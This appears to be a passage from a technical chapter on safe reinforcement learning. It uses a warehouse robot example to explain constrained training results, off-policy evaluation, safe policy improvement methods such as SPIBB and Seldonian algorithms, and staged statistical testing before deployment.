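| Task | PPO: return (cost) | Best within the budget: return (cost) | Change in return |
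|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past hazards | 64.5 (227.7) | 64.3 (24.4) | −0.3% |
| Six-legged walk with two feet off the ground | 16.8 (59.5) | 16.6 (12.1) | −1% |
| Reach goals among hazards | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | −6% |
| Circle inside a boundary | 127.0 (45.0) | 114.5 (24.7) | −10% |
| Humanoid run with a speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | −55% |
| Two-legged walk past hazards | 8,262 (15.0) | 9,137 (16.2) | +11% |

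How much return a safe policy gives up depends mainly on how directly the reward conflicts with the constraint. Running fast earns the humanoid reward but also counts against its safety limit, so it has to give up more than half its return. The block-pusher can go round the hazards with almost no loss. A harder constraint can eliminate nearly all the return. When the six-legged robot had to keep all but its centre feet off the ground, PPO earned 15.6 by ignoring the constraint, but no method that stayed within the safety limit earned more than 0.1.

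These figures make the constrained methods look better than any one of them is, because the table shows the best of seven for each task and no method was best throughout. On the block-pushing task, for example, the Lagrangian version of PPO got a return of 26.6, compared with 64.3 for the best method. It stayed within the budget in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but had the highest safe return in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty whenever the policy exceeds the budget, had the highest safe return in eight but stayed within the budget in only 71%.

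Poor tuning can also be mistaken for a loss of performance caused by safety constraints. In a separate test with three runs, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a setting that limits how far each update can change the policy. On the block-pushing task, this raised the return of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, higher than PPO's return in the main comparison, with costs still close to the budget. The test shows that most of the apparent loss came from poor tuning, though the constraint may still have lowered the return, since PPO might also have improved with the same change.

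A policy can be safe at the end of training even if the training run was dangerous. Tomilin and colleagues analysed the training of four methods. On the humanoid task, all four ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess over the whole run was larger than the budget. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy, stayed within the budget but barely learned to run. P3O learned fastest on average across the tasks and also violated the constraint most on nearly all of them. PID control violated the constraint less than the plain Lagrangian method and learned at a similar speed overall.

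### When avoiding failure also helps

The two-legged walker in the table stayed within the budget even when training ignored costs. Falling counts as a cost in this task, but it also ends the episode, so the walker has to stay upright to keep collecting reward. No method exceeded the budget at any time in training. On a harder course, with hazards placed closer together, reward and safety conflicted. PPO reached a reward of 11,025 at a cost of 36.7, while the best policy within the budget reached 4,303.

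Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover, which learned more with a safety requirement than without one, is a stronger case. In the warehouse, the safer route can also earn more if a collision forfeits the payment. Suppose a fast route pays 5.5 and collides in 20% of deliveries, while a slower one pays 5 and collides in 4%. The fast route then earns 4.4 on average and the slow one 4.8, so a robot that maximizes only payment chooses the slow route. If customers pay despite collisions, it chooses the fast one.

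### Setting the dials

The builders first have to decide how long the robot should explore. Suppose that exploring costs 2.25 per delivery, the difference between the baseline's return of 4 and the best possible 6.25. Suppose also that, after $n$ exploratory deliveries, the final policy falls short of the best by $4.5/\sqrt n$. Over a working life of $K$ deliveries, the total loss is about

$$2.25\,n + \frac{4.5\,K}{\sqrt n},$$

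which is smallest at $n = K^{2/3}$. A robot that will make a million deliveries should spend 10,000 of them exploring, and one that will make only a thousand should spend 100. The builders will have to estimate the two constants from early results. At the corridor, the formula fails, because the shortfall stays at 3 however long the robot explores on its own side.

The return falls faster as pessimism increases. Because the robot can mix policies, its best return rises with the budget, but by less and less. Holding back 0.01 of the budget as an allowance for error lowers the return by 0.375 per delivery while the robot's target cost stays above 0.04. Below that, the robot has to mix its baseline with standing still, and each further 0.01 lowers the return by 1.0. Tomilin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the Lagrangian method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the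 budget from 25 to 15 reduced the return by much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

A large allowance therefore makes sense early in training, when the estimates are poor, but not permanently. In Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, the allowance never shrinks faster than the errors it has to cover. Builders who reduce it only because the return is disappointing may get the same result as the ActSafe tests, where the less cautious versions achieved higher returns but incurred safety costs.

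The budget can differ between training and deployment. If the robot explores for 10,000 deliveries, raising the training budget from 0.10 to 0.16 doubles the baseline's margin and lets the robot try an unknown policy in 12.5% of deliveries instead of 6.25%. This could cause 600 more collisions. Lowering the deployment budget by 0.001 would prevent 1,000 collisions over a million later deliveries. A looser training budget can therefore reduce total harm, but people who work in the aisles during training may reasonably refuse to bear the risk for those who come later. Training in a fenced test hall avoids this conflict because the builders can raise the budget only there.

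Before exploring further, the builders should check whether it can still help. They can use the dynamics model to compare the best return among policies that pass the pessimistic check with the best return among policies that are within the budget under some plausible dynamics. If the two returns are close, the robot can stop exploring. If they are far apart and the robot still encounters much uncertainty within its safe set, more deliveries should bring them closer.

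If exploration is merely slow, the builders' money is often best spent on a better baseline. Raising the baseline's margin from 0.01 to 0.05 lets the robot try unknown policies about five times as often. A baseline that already does the task reasonably well also reduces the loss in the meantime, as in SOOPER's race-car test. But if the robot has little left to learn within its safe set and the gap remains, as at the corridor, the builders should spend the money on a person who can drive the robot across.

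## Choosing the policy to deploy

When the warehouse robot stops exploring, its builders have many policies to choose from. Training with five random seeds for each of four sets of settings gives 20 final policies, and each run also leaves earlier versions, called *checkpoints*. The builders have no written reward function and only a learned simulator, so any ranking of these policies is uncertain.

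### Why a good test score can mislead

Rahtz and colleagues ran into this problem with ReQueST, which learns a reward model from judgements of imagined behaviour. They held out some of the reward sketches and measured how well each reward model predicted them. They made sure this test set contained every important situation, since a careless split could have left out the few clips of an agent eating an apple. Even so, the test error was a relatively poor guide to how well the resulting agent performed.

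The paper gives two reasons. The clips came from random actions or from a search for extreme predicted rewards, so they did not represent the states a deployed agent visits. The agent was also sensitive to exact reward values, because those values determined when it received its bonus for eating an apple. Contractors could not judge distances consistently enough to provide such exact values, especially in blurred clips.

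The researchers' dynamics model did not stay coherent for an entire episode or match the real arena closely, so they could not use it to test whole agents. Steering through the learned simulator by hand while watching a graph of the predicted reward gave the strongest evidence, but nobody can do that for hundreds of settings. They also began to build a small test set of carefully sketched clips, but gave up because it took too long for six versions of the arena. In the end, they chose the settings by running the agents in the arena itself. Doing the same in the warehouse would mean running every bad candidate around people.

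Many benchmark results in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from fixed recordings, come from settings that researchers chose separately for each dataset. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls this overly optimistic for practical use, where nobody can measure returns in the environment, and instead uses one configuration for each family of tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms on 114 datasets and found that the choice of settings can change which algorithm looks best. The choice of benchmark tasks can also change this, so a published ranking gives the builders only weak guidance about their own robot.

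An easy alternative is to rank policies by the value that the training algorithm predicts for them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) did this for policies that decide how long to hold buses at stops, then ran each policy for 100 simulated episodes. Policies that had learned nothing useful had low predicted values and also scored low in simulation. This ranking can screen out failed policies, but if the algorithm overestimates the value of a risky policy, that policy moves to the top.

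### Ranking the candidates pessimistically

The builders should first discard every policy whose pessimistic cost exceeds the budget. They should then rank the rest by pessimistic return, which is the predicted return minus an allowance for model error. Suppose policy P has a predicted return of 6 and an allowance of 2, while policy Q has a predicted return of 5 and an allowance of 0.5. Q ranks higher because its pessimistic return is 4.5 and P's is 4. P may still be the better policy, but the data do not support choosing it.

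Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each policy's return separately can be too cautious when the same uncertainty affects all the policies. Suppose the floor may be dry or slick. On a dry floor, the baseline earns 4 and a new policy earns 5. On a slick floor, the baseline earns 3 and the new policy earns 3.8. The builders might reject the new policy because its worst return, 3.8, is below the baseline's best, even though it beats the baseline by at least 0.8 on either floor. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proposes choosing the policy whose smallest improvement over the baseline, across all plausible models, is largest. Keeping the baseline is always an option and gives an improvement of zero, so the chosen policy cannot be worse than the baseline if the true model is among the plausible ones. Finding this policy exactly is NP-hard.

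Real trials can resolve some of the remaining uncertainty. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of trials among several pretrained policies while fine-tuning continues. The goal is to perform nearly as well as the policy one would choose with perfect knowledge. Trials in the warehouse can cause collisions, so the builders should run them only with policies that have passed the pessimistic check.

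### The last policy or a mixture

Since a Lagrangian training run can end on a policy that exceeds the budget, the builders have to choose between the last policy, an earlier checkpoint and a random draw before each delivery. The robot must then follow the drawn policy for the whole delivery, because switching between two safe policies at every step can be dangerous. If policy $i$ has an estimated return of $\hat V_r^i$ and an estimated cost of $\hat V_c^i$, the best probabilities $w_i$ for the draw solve

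$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\hat V_r^i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\hat V_c^i\le d,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w_i\ge 0 .$$

With a single budget, at most two policies need a positive probability, so the robot does not have to store every checkpoint. But a mixture of two policies usually uses the whole budget, so slightly underestimating either policy's cost can put it over. A single policy that passes the check and earns nearly as much reward is the better choice, and it is easier to explain to the people in the aisles.

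### Estimating a policy from old recordings

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from recordings of another one. The classical method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded deliveries that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If the baseline policy $\pi_0$ produced $n$ deliveries with returns $R_i$, the estimate for policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V^{\pi}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}{\pi_0(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)} .$$

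This needs no dynamics model and is correct on average if the baseline has some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Over long episodes, however, the weights can become very large. Suppose the baseline takes the usual action with probability 10/11 at each of 100 steps, and the new policy always takes it. The ratio is 1.1 per step, so a delivery in which the baseline took the usual action throughout has a weight of $1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800$. Only about one delivery in 13,800 is like this, and all the others have a weight of zero.

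With 10,000 recorded deliveries, there is a 48% chance that none of them counts. The estimated return and the estimated collision cost are then both zero, so the policy looks unrewarding but perfectly safe. The builders should therefore estimate the probability of a delivery *without* a collision, so that missing data make the policy look less safe.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a method for calculating a lower confidence bound from such weighted returns. The method cuts off very large values, and if no value is negative, this can only lower the estimate. In the example, if the new policy collides in 6% of deliveries, the builders would need about 65 million recordings to show with this bound that the policy stays within the budget of 0.10.

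*Fitted* methods avoid the product of ratios by learning a function that predicts the remaining cost from each state and action under the new policy. Choosing between several such functions is difficult because the obvious test can give the wrong one a better score. Suppose the robot leaves the loading bay and is equally likely to enter a crowded aisle, where it collides with probability 0.20, or an empty one, where it never collides. The test takes the difference between each prediction and the cost incurred plus the next prediction, squares it, and adds up the squares over a delivery.

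| Function | Loading bay | Crowded aisle | Empty aisle | Average squared error per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.085 |

Squared error favors the wrong function, even though that function understates the danger of the crowded aisle. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that squaring adds the randomness of the outcome to the error, by an amount that depends on the function. They instead multiply the unsquared error by the difference between two candidate functions and then average. The result is 0 for the correct function, because its errors cancel in every aisle, and 0.0025 for the wrong one. They select the function with the smallest result in its worst comparison, after subtracting a penalty in case no candidate is exactly right.

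The simplest version of this method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and about as good on the DeepOPE benchmark. The simplest version's guarantee depends on a technical condition. A second version avoids this condition by bringing back a form of importance weighting. Both versions select an estimate of one policy's value, so the builders still have to compare the policies afterwards.

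A third option is to test each policy in a dynamics model. The model used for training is the worst choice, because the policy may have learned to exploit its errors. A second model, fitted to deliveries that were not used in training, will reveal some of these errors, but not those caused by situations that are missing from all the recordings.

### A test with the baseline as the default

Using an estimated return to decide whether to deploy a policy requires a rule for when to reject it. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a minimum return and an allowed error probability $\delta$. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded trajectories to find one candidate policy, preferably one that looks likely to pass the test that follows. It then uses the other four fifths to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.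 If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

They compared three ways of calculating the bound at $\delta = 0.05$, which permits a 5% error rate, on samples from a distribution with a few very large values. Only the strict inequality, which assumes almost nothing, guarantees that error rate, but its bound was so conservative that it made no errors in 100,000 trials. Student's t-test had an error rate below 5% on small samples, and the rate approached 5% as the samples grew. A *bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, stayed near 5% throughout.

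On a task in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the strict version could improve the policy with 900 trajectories. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the initial policy reduced this to 400. The limit also keeps importance weights small. If the robot's new policy moves only a tenth as far from the baseline, the per-step ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.01, and the largest weight over 100 steps is 2.7 instead of 13,800. Off-policy tests therefore work better for a series of small policy changes than for one large change.

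The t-test needs more care when the measured quantity is harm. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses it to calculate an upper bound on a safety measure before a policy is released. A small sample tends to miss rare large weights, which makes an upper bound too optimistic, although it makes a lower bound too cautious.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea from low returns to any harm that a user can measure. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, if it satisfies

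$$\Pr\left(g(a(D))\le 0\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive if that policy behaves in the undesirable way. The user has to recognise the harm in a recording but need not know how often each policy causes it.

The Seldonian algorithm was tested on simulated people with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy calculates the insulin dose before a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. An ordinary algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it improved on the initial policy with one to five months of data. It does not protect against harms that the user never thought of.

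In that test, $g$ compared the new policy's harm with the initial policy's. The same comparison would reject a warehouse policy with an expected cost of 0.08 because the baseline's is 0.04, even though the budget allows 0.10. The builders can instead define $g$ as the expected cost minus 0.10. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a driving policy only when the candidate's lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. If that estimate is too low, a worse policy can pass. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a new policy abstain when it is uncertain, uses the baseline in those cases, and then tests the combination on separate data.

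The risk of approving a bad policy grows as the procedure is repeated. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) put the probability of ever approving one in $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$, but Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$ in the paper's errata. With $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so no longer limits the risk.

### Changing only what the data cover

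*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that restricts how the new policy can differ from the baseline. SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state in the recordings. Where the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. Suppose the baseline turns left at a junction with probability 0.5, goes straight with 0.3 and turns right with 0.2, and only right turns fall below the threshold. SPIBB keeps the 0.2 for right turns and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of left and straight has the higher estimated value.

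In a small grid world, an ordinary algorithm improved on the baseline on average but quite often learned a catastrophic policy, sometimes from large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that one or two lucky outcomes made them look excellent. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except with very low thresholds and little data. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep-learning algorithm learned policies much worse than the baseline, while a neural-network version of SPIBB improved on the baseline on average and, with thresholds of 8 or more, in the worst 10% of runs as well.

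The theorem behind SPIBB says much less. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and returns of at most $V_{\max}$, it allows the new policy to fall short of the baseline by up to

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{predicted improvement}.$$

For the toy warehouse with 100 states and 5 actions, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$, a threshold of 20 makes the first term about 225, although no return exceeds 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 100 million recordings of each action in each state. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes how to calculate the threshold from the chosen loss and confidence. If the builders do not know the baseline's probabilities, they can estimate them from the recordings, a case studied in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019).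 *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to agents that learn online with a world model, by keeping each update close to the current policy.

All these results concern the return. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out that SPIBB's "safety" means doing about as well as a baseline assumed to be safe. They add a shield calculated from the same recordings. For each action, they calculate the highest chance of still reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities that fit the data. The policy may use only actions for which this chance is above $1-\theta$. Building the shield requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not how likely those transitions are.

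On four benchmarks, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze with moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. But the shield doesn't account for risk already taken, so the risks it allows at individual steps can add up, as with the shield of Abel and colleagues. A shielded policy therefore still needs to be tested on whole deliveries.

### Testing in stages

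The final evidence must come from running the chosen policy. If its true collision probability were 1% or more, the chance of $n$ deliveries in a row without a collision would be at most $0.99^n$. This bound falls below 5% at $n=299$, so 299 collision-free deliveries show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Suppose the builders test all 20 candidates this way, and each has a true collision rate of 1%. Each candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each candidate, so each must complete 597 deliveries without a collision. Testing all 20 takes up to 11,940 deliveries.

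Choosing one candidate with other data and testing only that one takes fewer test deliveries, again 299. This works only if the test deliveries are new. A policy that came first among 20 on a set of recordings probably ranked first partly by luck, and testing it on the same recordings counts that luck again. For the same reason, the builders can't repair a policy after a failed test and count the old deliveries towards the next one.

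A test that allows no collisions is too strict for a budget of 0.10. It would take only 29 deliveries, but the robot's baseline policy, with an expected cost of 0.04, would pass 31% of the time. A more useful test uses 200 deliveries and allows at most 12 collisions.

| True expected cost | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.08 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 3% |

Policies that only just meet the budget will usually fail, so the builders should aim well below it. They also have to fix the number of deliveries in advance. If they checked the count after every delivery and stopped as soon as it looked good enough, an unsafe policy would have many chances to pass.

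The test can hurt people, so it should not be the first time the policy runs. The robot can start in a closed hall with padded dummies, move to the warehouse with an attendant who can stop it, and then work alone before the rest of the fleet gets the policy. An early stage that can only reject a policy cannot raise the chance that the builders approve a bad one, so it needs no statistical correction.

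Releasing the policy to one robot first also limits the damage from a mistake. If 50 robots each make 100 deliveries a day and the new policy's expected cost is 0.15 collisions per delivery instead of 0.05, releasing it to the whole fleet causes 500 additional collisions on the first day, compared with 10 for one robot. If the policy will run with a runtime fallback after deployment, the test needs the same fallback, because the result applies to the policy and the fallback together.

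### What a passed test leaves open

If the builders measure success with the learned reward model, a test at 95% confidence can show only that the new policy has a higher *predicted* reward. The agent that exploited the apple bonus in the arena of Rahtz and colleagues could have passed such a test, and more data would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion that its policy was better. The researchers could see the problem because they counted apples and falls. In the warehouse, people have to judge a fresh sample of real deliveries, and a bumper or an observer has to count the collisions.

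A count of collisions also does not measure how severe they are. If one collision in 1,000 causes a serious injury, 200 test deliveries will almost certainly not include a serious injury.

Every result also assumes that conditions after deployment resemble those in the test. Thomas and colleagues state this as a condition of their guarantees and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because users change. Suppose the robot collides in 2% of deliveries through quiet aisles and 20% of those through crowded ones. If a tenth of the test deliveries go through crowded aisles, the expected cost is 0.038. Before Christmas, half of deliveries might, which would raise the expected cost to 0.11 and put the same policy over budget.

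If the builders record results separately for quiet and crowded aisles, they can recalculate the cost when only the proportion of crowded aisles changes. They need to test the policy again if the floor surface or brakes change, if the crates get heavier, or if they train the policy further, since training changes the policy they tested.

### A choice between three policies and the baseline

Suppose the builders have narrowed the 20 candidates to three. A is the last policy of the run with the highest predicted return, B is an earlier checkpoint of that run, and C comes from a different seed.

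| Policy | Pessimistic return | Predicted cost | Allowance for error | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| C | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | 4.0 | 0.04 | Known | 0.04 |

A fails the pessimistic check, although its predicted cost is within the budget. The robot could still use A for 40% of its deliveries and B for the rest. This mixture has a pessimistic cost of exactly 0.10 and a pessimistic return of 5.7, slightly more than B alone. But even if the predicted costs are right, the mixture's true cost would be 0.066, and it would pass the test of 200 deliveries less than half the time. B would pass about 80% of the time, so the builders choose B.

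After a trial in the hall, the robot makes 200 deliveries in the warehouse using B, with an attendant present, and collides 9 times, which is within the limit of 12. The builders also want to know whether B earns more than the baseline, so people score the same deliveries. The scores average 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2.5. This average is below the reward model's pessimistic figure of 5.5. The collision test has used 3.2 of the 5 percentage points of permitted error, which leaves 1.8 for the return. With a 1.8% chance of error, the lower bound on the average return is about 4.5, above the baseline's 4. The builders deploy B on one robot.

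They also decide in advance to switch back to the baseline if the robot collides 20 or more times in any batch of 200 deliveries. If the true collision rate stays at 0.05 per delivery, this rule causes a false alarm in about one in 375 batches. If Christmas crowds raise the rate to 0.11, each batch has about a 70% chance of triggering the switch.

If B had collided 13 times in the test, it would have failed, even though 13 collisions in 200 deliveries is a rate of only 6.5%. The builders could not then have given C the same test with the same limit, because two tests with a 3.2% chance of error each can have a combined chance of error above the permitted 5%. To keep C as a backup, they would have had to set a limit of 11 collisions for each policy before the first delivery. Without that plan, the robot would return to its baseline policy until the builders had designed a new test with its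 own share of the permitted error.
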